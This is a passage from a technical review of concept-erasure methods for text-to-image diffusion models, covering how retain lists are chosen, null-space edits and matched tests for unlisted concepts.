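Developers can reduce the risk by removing synonyms of the target from the pool before training. When Bui and colleagues tested erasure, they generated images from each candidate word and counted it as a synonym if the classifier put the target among its top five predictions for more than half of the images. A developer could use the same check to find words to remove. They would need to choose the threshold carefully, because ResNet-50 often lists one dog breed among its predictions for another, and a strict rule would remove the breeds most in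 need of protection.

AGE also has trouble erasing many targets. After it was used to erase all 25 NetFive classes with the ImageNet pool, the classifier still listed the target among its top five guesses in about a third of the images that should have lost it, compared with about a fifth for ESD. AGE preserved other classes better, with 91.8 per cent of their images passing the top-five test, compared with 72.1 per cent for ESD. Instruments similar to the erased ones scored 80.4 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent for ESD.

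### Concepts that share a picture with the target

A shortlist built from text similarity can miss concepts that appear with the target but don't resemble it. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (ICLR 2026), look for these concepts in images of the target.

Stars don't look like Van Gogh, but pictures in his style often have a starry sky. Kim and colleagues found that after several methods erased the style, the edited models often failed to draw stars. For a garbage truck, a moving van is a similar concept because it could take the truck's place in a picture, while a road is a companion because it usually appears with the truck.

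Concepts that often appear with the target may degrade because the edit changes the images the model generates for the target, which also contain those concepts. Kim and colleagues suggest that CLIP contributes by giving overlapping embeddings to things that often occur together. They don't test either explanation separately.

#### Mining the target's own images

Their method, ReCARE, builds its retain set in four steps:

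1. Generate 500 images of the target with the unedited model, using a prompt such as "A painting in the style of Van Gogh".
2. For each image, find the 50 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary that match it best. Keep the 100 tokens that turn up most often across all the images.
3. Sort these tokens into six clusters and measure how far each cluster is from the target. Discard the nearest cluster, which should contain other names for the target, and the farthest, which should contain irrelevant words.
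4. Within the remaining clusters, remove the tokens that pull their cluster's average towards the target.

The distance in step 3 is $\|t-(t\cdot e)\,e\|$, the length of the part of a token's embedding $t$ perpendicular to the target's embedding $e$. For nudity, the candidates include "naked", which is too close to the target, and "scarlett", which is irrelevant. Step 4 removes less obvious problems such as "stripped" and "body". Between 40 and 70 words usually remain, and the selection takes less than two minutes once the images exist.

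The list for nudity includes "person", "woman", "human" and "figure", so it fills the most serious gap in the text-based shortlist. The list for Van Gogh includes "stars", "moonlight" and "mountains". The list for the tench, a freshwater fish, includes "freshwater" and "bait", but also the names of other fish, such as "perch", "pike" and "bass". CLIP evidently matches pictures of tench with these names, so the procedure finds some similar concepts as well as companions.

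During training, ReCARE penalises changes in how the model handles prompts such as "a photo of" followed by a word from this list. It also uses the listed words to construct the anchor. To make the erasure harder to undo, it borrows STEREO's procedure of learning artificial words that can bring the target back, then erasing those too. Training, including that procedure, takes about half an hour on an H100, a newer data-centre processor.

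#### How well the companions survive

Kim and colleagues measure survival with the CARE score. They choose one companion for each target and generate images of it with prompts such as "a calm depiction of stars". CLIP then compares each image with the word "stars" and with the names of everyday objects from COCO. The score is the share of images for which "stars" is the best match. Across five models and three companions, it correlated strongly with human judgments of whether the companion was present ($r=0.905$).

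The last column of the table shows how often nudity reappeared under an attack that learns a new word for the erased concept.

| Method | "Person" after erasing nudity | "Stars" after erasing Van Gogh | "Freshwater" after erasing tench | Nudity after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 56.8% |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 53.4% |
| AGE | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 27.3% |
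| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 65.5% |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 19.6% |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 11.1% |

ReCARE keeps all three companions at about their original level and resists the attack best on nudity. Other methods can also preserve a companion. ESD scores 0.89 for "person", and MACE, which is not in the table, scores 0.95. The severe losses on "person" come from AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which both aim to make the target difficult to recover. AdvUnlearn even penalises changes to retained concepts, so listing concepts to retain is clearly not enough. A method that keeps one companion can still lose another, as MACE does when it scores only 0.05 for "stars" after erasing Van Gogh, lower than any score in the table. AGE's high score for "freshwater" is less impressive because the model still drew a tench in 64 per cent of images without any attack.

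Other methods did better than ReCARE on some tests. STEREO was slightly better at preventing recovery of Van Gogh's style. On a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, a detector counted 37 exposed body parts in ReCARE's images, 31 in AGE's and 20 in STEREO's, down from 209 in the original model's.

Filtering the list matters more for erasure than for preservation. When Kim and colleagues used all 100 candidates for nudity, skipping steps 3 and 4, the score for "person" fell from 0.94 to 0.88, while the attack's success rate rose from 11 to 27 per cent. The unfiltered list protected words such as "naked", which made nudity easier to recover.

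#### Problems with the score

All three companions in the table are on ReCARE's own retain lists. So are the ten nudity-related concepts in a further test, where ReCARE averaged 0.95 and AGE 0.79. The scores therefore show that ReCARE protects the concepts on those lists.

CLIP also helps both choose the words and grade the images. To check whether this matters, Kim and colleagues repeated the nudity evaluation with SigLIP, another model that matches images with text. They write that the methods kept the same order, but their figures don't support this. AdvUnlearn scores 0.80 with SigLIP, far above the original model's 0.47. That could be a misprint for 0.08, since they call AdvUnlearn one of the weakest methods. Even if it is, STEREO comes last by a wide margin with CLIP but beats both AGE and ESD with SigLIP. ReCARE does well with either model, but the ranking of the other methods depends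 on which one is used.

Small differences in the score probably mean little. Increasing the preservation weight from 1 to 1.5 lowered the score for "person" from 0.94 to 0.82, though one would expect the score to rise. The study also reports 0.79 for AGE in one place and 0.56 in another. The 0.56 matches AGE's overall rating in the main results, so it is probably a copying error.

#### The obvious word may not be the best one

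Before building ReCARE, Kim and colleagues compared versions of STEREO that differed only in the words it uses to keep other concepts intact. They erased nudity with each version, generated images for "A person", and used an object detector to count how many contained a person.

| Words protected | Images with a person |
|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 44% |
| 3,000 common English words | 71% |
| GPT-5's suggestions | 68% |
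| "Person" | 64% |
| "Figure" | 92% |

GPT-5 named beaches, saunas, yoga and bracelets when asked for harmless things that often occur with nudity. These are reasonable answers about the world, but they don't describe what Stable Diffusion draws for "a nude person". Looking for these concepts in the generator's own images avoids this problem.

The last two rows are harder to explain. Protecting "figure" preserved people much better than protecting "person" did, even though the test prompt used the word "person". "Figure" is common in titles of nude art, so perhaps it covers more of the pictures that the erasure affects. Kim and colleagues offer no explanation beyond the general importance of vocabulary, and this is a single preliminary experiment. Still, it suggests that listing a concept's name may not always be the best way to protect it.

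### Gaps in the pool and repairs one at a time

Neither kind of search would find the oboe when the erased concept is a garbage truck. Oboes don't appear in pictures of garbage trucks, so ReCARE wouldn't list them. Adversarial preservation could in principle detect the damage, because it measures change rather than resemblance, but only if "oboe" were in the pool. Narrowing the pool to the hundred nearest words almost certainly removes it. A developer could add the model's weakly learned concepts to the pool after the narrowing step, though this would slow the search slightly.

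These searches can also miss concepts whose names have more than one word. ReCARE chooses from CLIP's individual tokens, so it can list "freshwater" but not "bell cote". The list of common English words has much the same limitation. The ImageNet classes include longer names, which may be one reason that pool worked so well for AGE.

Adversarial preservation also repairs only one word, or one blend of words, per update. With 1,000 updates and a pool of 100 words, each word would get about ten repairs if the search spread them evenly. While one word is being repaired, the edit can keep damaging the rest. Bui and colleagues suggest searching for several sensitive concepts at once, with a constraint on how they may diverge, but leave this to future work. A rule to keep the choices varied would be important, because the five most damaged entries in a pool could easily be five names for nearly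 the same thing.

ReCARE's mined words could also go into the pool for adversarial preservation, which could then choose "person" when erasing nudity. Neither study tests this combination.

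## How long the list should be and what it covers beyond its entries

The retain sets described so far range from a single neutral prompt to 999 artists. A longer list explicitly covers more concepts, but no list can name everything a user might ask for, so it matters whether protecting one concept also protects others like it. For a linear edit, such as a closed-form change to a value matrix, the exact answer follows from algebra, which also shows how a list can become too long.

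### How a list protects concepts that are not on it

Suppose a change $\Delta$ to a matrix leaves the output for every retained embedding exactly as it was, so that $\Delta r_i=0$ for each entry $r_i$. It then leaves every combination of the entries alone too, because

$$\Delta(c_1r_1+\dots+c_kr_k)=c_1\Delta r_1+\dots+c_k\Delta r_k=0$$

The set of all such combinations is the span of the list. Any unlisted embedding $u$ is the sum of a part inside the span and a part $u_\perp$ at right angles to it. The edit has no effect on the part inside, so any change to an unlisted concept comes only from $u_\perp$, which gives $\Delta u=\Delta u_\perp$.

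In a three-dimensional example, the retained concept is (1, 0, 0) and the target is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both have a first coordinate, so an edit that must preserve the retained concept can erase only the second, which it sets to zero in every embedding. Unlisted concept A, at (0.9, 0.1, 0.42), changes by 0.1, and unlisted concept B, at (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), changes by 0.6. Yet A and B are almost equally similar to the target, with cosine similarities of 0.78 and 0.84. B changes more because much of its similarity to the target comes from the second coordinate, which the list doesn't protect, while A's comes mostly from the first.

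For comparison, the table also shows two other edits. One uses no list and removes everything along the target's own direction. The other, in the last column, adds B to the list.

| Concept | Similarity to target | Loss with no list | Loss with one concept listed | Loss with B listed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Retained concept | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
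| B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0 |

One entry on the list reduces A's loss from 0.78 to 0.10, even though A is not on the list. However, the target keeps 0.8, the part it shares with the retained concept. How much that matters depends on what the shared part contains. If it contains only what all cartoon dogs have in common, the edited model may draw a cartoon dog that nobody would take for Snoopy, but if it contains his ears and nose, the erasure has failed.

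Adding B to the list protects B completely, but the target now keeps 0.92 and A loses more than before. The edit must also leave B unchanged, so its direction shifts partly towards the third axis, where A has a coordinate of 0.42. A longer list can therefore harm a concept that a shorter one protected. If the second entry were (0, 1, 0) instead of B, a combination of the two entries would equal the target exactly. The edit would then have nothing to remove, even though the list doesn't protect the third axis.

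This also explains why the list didn't help Pikachu in the Snoopy example. With the dot products chosen there, the only features Pikachu shares with Mickey or Hello Kitty are ones all three share with Snoopy, so there were no other shared features for the list to protect.

The example deletes part of the target, whereas UCE and many other methods replace the target with an anchor. A replacing edit can move the target all the way to its anchor while leaving the retained concept alone, because it can make the change along the second axis as large as it needs to be. If $e_\perp$ is the part of the target outside the span, the smallest edit that does this moves any concept $u$ by the fraction

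$$\frac{u\cdot e_\perp}{\|e_\perp\|^2}$$

of the distance from the target to the anchor. For A that is 17 per cent, and for B it is 100 per cent. With no list, the figures would be 78 and 84 per cent, so the list makes B worse off. The less of the target that lies outside the span, the harder the edit has to push on it, and every unlisted concept with a share in that remainder feels the push. A penalty on the size of the change limits this, but then the target doesn't move all the way.

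### Why fine-tuned models offer no such guarantee

The argument holds only if the change in the model's output is a linear function of the embedding. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a nonlinear network, and a nonlinear change can be zero at two points but not between them. For example, the function $x(1-x)$ is zero at 0 and 1 but 0.25 halfway between them. Similarly, a fine-tuned model could predict the same noise as before for "Mickey" and "Hello Kitty" but different noise for an embedding midway between them. The training penalty also doesn't reduce the change to exactly zero, even for listed concepts. Fine-tuning may still protect unlisted concepts, but a developer has to measure whether it does.

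Closed-form edits come closer to the ideal. If every token in a prompt has an embedding inside the span, the edited layers give the same output as before, and the image is identical because the rest of the network hasn't changed. However, CLIP's embedding of each token depends on the words before it, so "Pikachu" in "a sketch of Pikachu" has a slightly different embedding from the one the developer put on the list, and the difference may lie outside the span.

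The later layers are also nonlinear, so the size of a shift doesn't determine how much the picture changes. A's loss of 0.1 might ruin an image, while B's loss of 0.6 might have no visible effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that linear projections may not capture how concepts, especially closely entangled ones, interact in a large diffusion model. They also leave abstract concepts such as freedom, and compound ones such as a blue cat, largely untested.

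### Long lists leave less room for the edit

SPEED, which Li and colleagues first released in 2025 and later revised, puts the span argument into practice. It looks for the best erasure available within the null space, where the error on the retain set is zero. The number of dimensions available is

$$d-\text{rank}(R)$$

where $d$ is the length of an embedding and the rank is the number of independent directions among the retained embeddings. Each independent entry uses up one dimension. A name that other entries can already reproduce costs nothing and adds nothing.

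Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses text embeddings of length 768, so a list of 100 celebrities leaves at least 668 dimensions free. SPEED starts from 1,352 names for cartoon characters and 1,734 styles for artists. Either list is long enough to fill the space, which would protect every possible concept, including the one meant to be erased.

To erase anything with such a list, the method has to settle for an approximate null space. It breaks the space into perpendicular directions $u_i$, each with a singular value

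$$\lambda_i=\sum_{r\in R}(u_i\cdot r)^2$$

which measures how much of the retained concepts lies along that direction. A value of zero means that no retained concept uses the direction at all. When there are too few zeros, the method also edits along directions with small values, below 0.1 for characters and styles and below 0.0001 for large groups of celebrities. These directions do contain a little of the retained concepts, so the edit damages the very concepts that the list names. Li and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaEdit, an earlier null-space method designed for language models. With a short list it kept other concepts intact, but their images deteriorated as the list grew.

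#### Pruning by predicted shift

SPEED's main remedy is to shorten the list. It calculates the edit that would erase the target with no protection, measures how far that edit would shift each listed concept, and keeps only the concepts whose squared shift is above average. The dropped concepts took up dimensions even though the erasure would barely have shifted them.

Li and colleagues describe the predicted shift as a measure that reflects the model itself. But for a single target, ranking concepts by predicted shift is the same as ranking them by the size of their dot product with the target's text embedding, because the unprotected edit shifts each concept in proportion to $e\cdot r$, as in the Snoopy example. This is close to the text similarity that put "yeah" near "garbage truck" in an earlier section. Ranking this way does less harm here because the pool contains only characters or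 only artists. With several targets, the prediction adds information because it combines the shifts caused by all of them and depends on how far each target is from its anchor.

The prediction also doesn't account for the list's effect on the edit. In the worked example, A's loss changed from 0.78 to 0.10 to 0.25 as the list grew. A concept that looks safe under the unprotected edit could be at risk once protecting other concepts has changed the edit's direction. Recalculating the shifts for the whole original list after the edit would show whether this had happened, and would take only a matrix multiplication.

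#### Adding variations

After pruning, SPEED makes ten altered copies of each remaining concept to cover the area around it. Ordinary random noise tends to produce embeddings that don't correspond to any sensible picture, and protecting those wastes room. SPEED therefore adds noise only along the direction to which the value matrix responds least, so each copy still produces nearly the same value as the original. It then prunes the copies the same way it pruned the concepts.

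All of this noise lies along one line, so the copies can add at most one dimension to the span, however many there are. Their considerable benefit must have another cause. Repeated entries may raise the singular values of the directions they use, so that fewer of those directions fall below the cutoff and into the editable space.

SPEED exactly preserves two embeddings that every image depends on: the empty prompt and the marker that CLIP places at the start of every prompt.

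Li and colleagues tested the parts by erasing Van Gogh's style. The middle column is the FID against the original model's images, averaged over Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio.

| Version | CLIP score for Van Gogh | FID, four other painters | FID, COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain null-space edit | 27.20 | 50.4 | 26.3 |
| With the two fixed embeddings | 27.20 | 48.2 | 25.0 |
| With pruning added | 26.68 | 38.0 | 20.6 |
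| With random noise added | 26.30 | 32.6 | 21.0 |
| With directed noise instead | 26.29 | 29.4 | 20.4 |

Pruning helps most, improving the score for the other painters by ten points. It also improves the score on COCO captions, which suggests that dropping names didn't simply move the damage to unrelated pictures. Directed noise lowers the painters' score by almost nine more points, but random noise achieves more than half of that. Neither kind of noise makes much difference on the COCO captions. The two fixed embeddings help only slightly, which fits the earlier evidence that protecting neutral prompts does little for other concepts.

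The CLIP score for Van Gogh also falls, from 27.20 to 26.29, compared with 28.75 before any edit. Shortening the list improved both erasure and preservation, as one would expect if the original list was too long.

A list can also be too short. When Li and colleagues lowered the pruning threshold so that more names stayed on, both erasure and preservation got worse. When they raised it, erasure improved, but the other painters were preserved less well because too few names remained to represent them. Similarly, increasing the number of altered copies from one to ten helped the other painters, but increasing it from ten to twenty hurt them. The best settings come from erasing one painter and scoring four others, so a developer with a different target will probably need to tune them again.

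### Which concepts SPEED was scored on

In its best-known result, SPEED removed 100 celebrities at once in five seconds, while MACE, the closest competitor, took 29 minutes. The table shows how often a face-recognition tool identified the people in the images.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| SPEED | 5.9% | 85.5% |
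| MACE | 4.8% | 80.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 42.9% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| UCE | 0% | 20.9% |

SPEED loses only four points on the retained celebrities while erasing almost as thoroughly as MACE. However, the appendix shows that the 100 people in the last column are the retain set itself. The result therefore measures how well SPEED preserves the people on its list and doesn't test whether the protection reaches other celebrities. The other methods ran in their default configurations, so UCE may not have been protecting the same 100 people.

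The four-point loss is unexpected, since an exact null-space edit shouldn't cause any loss on listed concepts. Pruning may have removed some of the 100 names before the edit, and the test prompts put each name in a phrase such as "a portrait of", which changes its embedding. Separate scores for the pruned names would have shown how the edit affects people dropped from the list.

For characters, Li and colleagues collected names from Wikipedia's category pages and kept those with at least 500,000 page views between 2020 and 2023. They don't say whether the resulting list of 1,352 includes the characters they scored, such as Pikachu and Hello Kitty, but characters that famous almost certainly pass the threshold. Picasso and Monet are likewise almost certainly on the list of 1,734 styles, which comes from the UCE study. Snoopy would also pass the page-view threshold, so a developer who builds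 a list this way needs to remove the target from it.

The COCO captions are a better test of what happens beyond the list, because they mostly describe everyday scenes and the list contains only celebrities' names. As the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 50 to 100, the share of retained celebrities recognised fell from 89.1 to 88.5 to 85.5 per cent, while the FID on COCO captions rose from 30.0 to 39.2 to 45.0. Some of the rise in FID may be harmless variation, but results on the listed names evidently show only part of how much the model has changed.

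For nudity, SPEED's retain set contains only the empty prompt. Its FID on the COCO captions was then 37.8, barely better than UCE's 38.6. With 100 celebrities erased and a list of names to protect, SPEED's FID was 45.0 and UCE's was 185.5. The two tasks differ in much more than the list, but a null-space method can't show much advantage when it has almost nothing to protect.

### A list of six with adjustable protection

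At the other extreme, Upman and colleagues' method, CARE, uses a bank of only six retained concepts by default. CARE removes part of each cross-attention value while the model generates an image, without changing the model's weights. The bank helps determine which part to remove.

CARE builds on an earlier method, AdaVD, that removes whatever lies along the target's value vector $t$. CARE replaces that direction with

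$$d=\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}b_mb_m^\top+\gamma I\right)^{-1}t$$

where the $b_m$ are the value vectors of the $M$ retained concepts. The inverse shrinks the components of $t$ that the retained concepts use heavily. The number $\gamma$ controls how strongly it does so. When $\gamma$ is very large, the bank has no influence and CARE turns into AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ approaches the part of the target outside the span, as in the worked example.

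On the same three-coordinate embeddings, setting $\gamma=0.2$ makes the target lose 0.76 instead of 0.60, while the retained concept loses 0.22 instead of nothing. At $\gamma=1$, the target loses 0.94 and the retained concept loses 0.55. A null-space edit fully protects each listed concept and erases only as much of the target as that allows. CARE lets the developer relax this protection gradually. Real value vectors differ in length from those in this example, so these settings of $\gamma$ don't carry over directly.

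Because AdaVD is a special case of CARE, comparing the two isolates the effect of the bank better than most of the experiments described so far. Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee with several settings and checked how much the images of Tom Cruise changed:

| Setting | CLIP score for Bruce Lee | FID for Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVD (no bank) | 18.95 | 11.72 |
| $\gamma=1$ | 17.65 | 10.06 |
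| $\gamma=0.5$ | 17.27 | 7.56 |
| $\gamma=0.2$ | 17.19 | 6.53 |
| $\gamma=0.1$ | 30.01 | 4.42 |
| $\gamma=0.05$ | 29.99 | 4.09 |

At $\gamma=0.2$ the bank almost halves the damage to images of Tom Cruise. At 0.1 the erasure stops working, with a CLIP score close to the original model's 30.77. The change between these two values is abrupt, although Upman and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a continuous dial. The same jump occurs when they erase Melania Trump. A developer who sets $\gamma$ low to protect other concepts could end up with almost no erasure, and could mistake that for success by checking only a preservation score.

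Moderate protection also erased Bruce Lee slightly better than no protection did, although the geometry implies that it should remove less of his value vector. Upman and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the part that CARE leaves in place produces a clear picture of someone else, while AdaVD's stronger edit produces a muddled picture that CLIP still weakly matches to his name.

The number of concepts in the bank made little difference. A bank of two gave a CLIP score of 17.96 and an FID of 6.13, while banks of four to ten gave CLIP scores between 16.44 and 17.34 and FIDs between 5.72 and 6.53. Banks this small use hardly any of the available dimensions, so they avoid SPEED's problem.

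The choice of concepts in the bank mattered more. The default bank, whose members are kept separate from the target, did best. A bank of related concepts did worst, with a CLIP score of 22.88 and an FID of 9.98. Upman and colleagues say the erasure was weaker because a bank too close to the target also protects the target's identity. That doesn't explain the greater damage to Tom Cruise. In the worked example, listing B, the concept nearest to the target, turned the edit towards A, which suggests a reason for that damage.

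This seems to contradict the earlier advice to list the target's neighbours, but the two methods use their lists differently. FADE adds the neighbours to a penalty that competes with the erasure, while CARE uses its bank to determine which part of the target to remove, so a close neighbour can block the edit more easily in CARE. The evidence on bank types is also thin, because it comes from one target, one other celebrity and one random seed.

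CARE worked less well when erasing several targets at once. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, the other concepts changed less than with AdaVD, but Mickey's CLIP score rose from 19.93 to 22.55, meaning that more of him remained.

### Retaining every token that is not erased

PARSE, the method of Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, uses a far longer list than CARE's bank of six. It sorts every token in CLIP's vocabulary into a set to erase or a set to retain, and the retain set averages about 40,000 entries.

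PARSE does the sorting in three steps:

1. For each token, put it in a prompt such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and record how the prompt changes the model's noise prediction compared with the empty prompt. Average this over several random seeds and all the generation steps. Also store some images for each token.
2. Record the same thing for the target, and find the tokens (1,000 by default) that steer the model in the most similar way.
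3. Among these, mark for erasure the ones whose stored images consistently show the target according to CLIP. Retain all the others.

Step 1 takes about five hours on a group of H100 processors, but the developer has to do it only once per model. Step 3 keeps general words off the erase list. "Fruit" steers the model much as "apple" does, but pictures of fruit don't consistently contain apples, so PARSE retains "fruit" when erasing "apple".

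Measuring how a token steers the generator avoids the main weakness of text similarity. It compares how words change the picture, so "yeah" is unlikely to rank close to "garbage truck". Most of the methods described earlier would use such a ranking to choose which concepts to protect, but PARSE uses it to choose which ones to erase and protects whatever remains.

#### Where the room to erase comes from

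PARSE protects the retained tokens by projection. It takes the value vectors of the tokens to erase, removes the part that lies in the span of the retained tokens' value vectors, and deletes what is left from every value the model computes. This is the same calculation as in the worked example, but with 40,000 retained concepts instead of one.

According to the span argument, retaining forty thousand varied tokens should leave nothing to delete. A linear map produces the value vectors from text embeddings of length 768, so they occupy at most 768 dimensions in any layer. The retained tokens should fill all of these dimensions, in which case the vectors to erase lie entirely inside the retained span. For example, suppose the target is "garbage truck". Pictures of trucks don't consistently show garbage trucks, so PARSE presumably retains "truck". It may well retain "garbage" too, in which case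 both words in the target are protected.

Yet PARSE did erase concepts in tests by Saha and colleagues. A classifier found no garbage trucks in PARSE's images for direct prompts, and a detector found nudity in only 2.1 per cent of its images for a set of risky prompts. Neither the paper nor its supplement explains how PARSE can erase these concepts while preserving the retained tokens. The paper describes how PARSE turns the erased directions into a mutually perpendicular set, but neither document gives a limit on the number of retained directions or a cutoff like SPEED's.

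Another part of the method shows that the retained tokens must leave a good deal of the space unfilled. After the first edit, PARSE searches for new embeddings that bring the target back, and adds one to the erased directions only if more than 0.6 of its length lies outside both the erased and the retained span. If the retained tokens filled the space, no embedding could pass this test. Some must have passed, because this step cut the success rate of an attack that learns a new word for nudity from 24 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

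Either the tokens occupy far fewer dimensions than you would expect from so many, or the software keeps only the main directions and ignores the rest. SPEED's results with long lists make the second explanation more likely. In that case, PARSE's null space is also approximate, and some of its 40,000 tokens are not fully protected. The paper doesn't give the cutoff that would determine which ones.

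The size of the retain set is also slightly puzzling. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, and at most 1,000 of them are candidates for erasure at the default setting, so the retain set should have more than 48,000 entries. Perhaps Saha and colleagues left out the nonsensical tokens.

#### How well the retained tokens survive

Saha and colleagues measured preservation on the retained tokens themselves, for ten targets. PARSE did better than the other methods, but all of these concepts were on the list, like the 100 celebrities in the SPEED test. Their headline result is an FID of 14.24 after erasing nudity, almost identical to the original model's 14.23. They describe this as a comparison with the unedited model, but that model would then score zero, so the reference must be real photographs. A model can match real photographs well and still have changed a great deal, as the ESD figures showed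 earlier.

Another test erases five Imagenette classes and checks the other five. PARSE removed the erased classes completely. For the other five, the classifier's top five guesses included the correct class in 86.9 per cent of images. That is better than the eight other methods compared, the best of which, AdaVD, scored 82.6 per cent, but well below the original model's 97.6 per cent. The surviving classes have names such as "golf ball", whose ordinary words PARSE presumably retains, so an exact guarantee for every retained token should have kept the score much closer to 97.6 per cent.

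The comparison also leaves out AGE, a search-based method. In its own study, AGE preserved 95.6 per cent on this test with a far smaller pool of concepts, though it erased slightly less.

Some of PARSE's loss may occur because the list contains only single words, whose embeddings change when they are part of a phrase. "Golf" and "ball", for example, have different embeddings in "golf ball" than they have alone. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that using single tokens and template prompts limits the method for concepts that take several words or depend on context. Even a list of the entire vocabulary therefore leaves out most of what people type, including prompts for oboes on a beach, small red wooden cars, and any celebrity whose name is longer than one token.

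## Testing concepts that were not on the list

Most of the preservation scores in the last few sections are for concepts on the method's own list, so they don't measure how well the method preserves unlisted concepts such as Pikachu.

A held-out test scores concepts that the developer deliberately kept off the list. If one of these concepts still scores 90 per cent after the edit, the list may have protected it, or the edit may not have harmed it even without the list. To find out which, the tester has to run the same edit without the list and compare the scores.

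### A matched comparison

The test works best with a target that has plenty of close relatives, such as a dog breed. It takes five steps:

1. Choose concepts that are about equally similar to the target, and sort them into pairs with about the same score on the original model.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. One concept goes on the retain list and the other stays off it.
3. Erase the target twice, once with no retain set and once with the list, and keep the anchor and training settings the same.
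4. Generate images of every concept with the original model and both edited models, starting from the same noise, and score them.
5. Swap the two concepts in each pair and repeat, so that every concept has a turn on the list and a turn off it.

A coin toss decides which concepts go on the protection list because a developer choosing by hand would probably list the concepts that looked most at risk. The unlisted concepts would then be the safer ones, and their good scores would make the list seem to protect them more than it does.

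With $S$ for the score of a group of concepts, the share of the damage that the list prevents is

$$P=\frac{S_{\text{list}}-S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{none}}}$$

The following numbers are invented:

| Concepts | Original model | Edit without list | Edit with list | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 95% | 40% | 90% | 91% |
| Unlisted, equally similar | 95% | 40% | 70% | 55% |

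Without a list, both groups of concepts lose 55 points. With the list, the concepts on it keep 50 of those points and the concepts off it keep 30, so 60 per cent of the protection carries over. The unlisted concepts' score of 70 per cent has to be compared with their score without the list. If they had also scored 70 per cent without it, none of the protection would have carried over.

The edits with and without the list must also erase the target about equally well. In the Snoopy example from the first section, listing Mickey and Hello Kitty reduced Pikachu's shift from 40 to 33 per cent, a 17 per cent reduction. None of that reduction was protection carrying over to Pikachu, because a gentler edit without a list also shifts Pikachu by 33 per cent when it moves Snoopy only as far as the edit with the list does. A tester can correct for this by adjusting the strength of each edit until the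 target scores the same in both.

An average can also hide a few very low scores. Ten unlisted concepts average 70 per cent if each scores 70, but also if seven score 95 and three score about 12. Users would notice those three, so the results should include the lowest scores as well as the average. Where the edit without a list does hardly any damage, the formula divides by a number close to zero. With 200 images of a concept, a score of 70 per cent has a standard error of about three points, so a fall from 95 to 93 is too small to show whether a list helped.

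If a method searches a pool of candidate concepts to choose which to protect, the held-out concepts have to be removed from the pool itself. They also stop being held out if the developer uses their test results to choose thresholds or preservation weights.

None of the studies described so far runs this whole comparison, but several contain pieces of it.

### FADE's 95 unlisted neighbours

FADE protects the five classes whose images look most like the target's. To see whether the protection reaches further, Thakral and colleagues tested the 100 classes nearest to each target, including the five on the list and 95 others. They report that accuracy stayed above 75 per cent in both groups and conclude that FADE generalises well beyond its list.

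However, FADE's list consists of the five classes nearest to the target, so the other 95 are all farther away. Damage tends to shrink with distance, so erasure would have damaged these classes less anyway. Many of them are not close to the target, since Oxford Flowers, the source of three of the targets, has only 102 classes, and the 100 nearest to the yellow iris are almost all the other flowers in the dataset.

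Seventy-five per cent is also a low minimum. The lowest-scoring listed class, the gazania flower, scored 77.5 per cent, down from 93.5 per cent in the original model. Thakral and colleagues don't give the original model's scores for the 95 unlisted classes, so the losses in those classes are unknown.

A better comparison is hidden in the same ranking, at the edge of the list. The fifth neighbour is the last one FADE protects and the sixth is the first one it doesn't, yet the two are often almost equally similar to the target:

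| Target | Fifth neighbour (listed) | Sixth neighbour (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|
| Barn swallow | Cerulean warbler, 91.65% | Blue grosbeak, 91.58% |
| Blanket flower | Osteospermum, 89.94% | Barbeton daisy, 89.86% |
| Yellow iris | Buttercup, 91.55% | Hippeastrum, 91.33% |
| Black tern | Common tern, 93.35% | Elegant tern, 93.03% |

For seven of the nine targets, the gap is less than 0.7 points. If the protection stopped where the list stops, accuracy should drop between the fifth neighbour and the sixth. Thakral and colleagues instead report that accuracy keeps improving from the nearest class to the tenth. This is probably the best sign in their study that the protection reaches past the list, and it is more persuasive than the 95 classes. But the same pattern would appear if the edit would not have harmed the fifth or sixth class even without protection.

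#### Does the loss ablation supply the missing control?

The run without the adjacency loss, described earlier, looks like an edit without a list, but it isn't one. FADE's erasing loss also uses the five neighbours, because it pushes the target towards them. To remove the list completely, one has to drop both losses and keep only the guidance loss. Thakral and colleagues did train such a version on the Welsh springer spaniel:

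| Losses used | Target erased | Average accuracy on the five listed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 95.5% |
| Guidance | 31.8% | 78.2% |
| Guidance and adjacency | 28.0% | 95.1% |
| Erasing | 43.6% | 90.4% |
| Erasing and adjacency | 100.0% | 76.1% |

The two guidance runs nearly meet the conditions for a matched comparison, because they erase the target about equally and differ only in whether the training protects the neighbours. By the formula above, protecting the listed classes prevents 97 per cent of the damage to them. But this result comes from an edit that mostly failed, since the spaniel still appeared in about 70 per cent of the images.

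Comparing the last two rows is misleading because they differ in how much was erased. Adding the adjacency loss to the erasing loss lowers accuracy on the listed neighbours from 90 to 76 per cent, but it also raises erasure from 44 to 100 per cent. Complete erasure does more damage than partial erasure, so the drop in accuracy does not show that protecting the neighbours harmed them.

These figures cover only the five listed neighbours, so the ablation doesn't supply the control for the other 95. The model trained with guidance alone already existed, so the researchers only needed to use it to generate images of the unlisted breeds. A version that actually erased the spaniel would have been a more useful control, though.

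#### Distant classes

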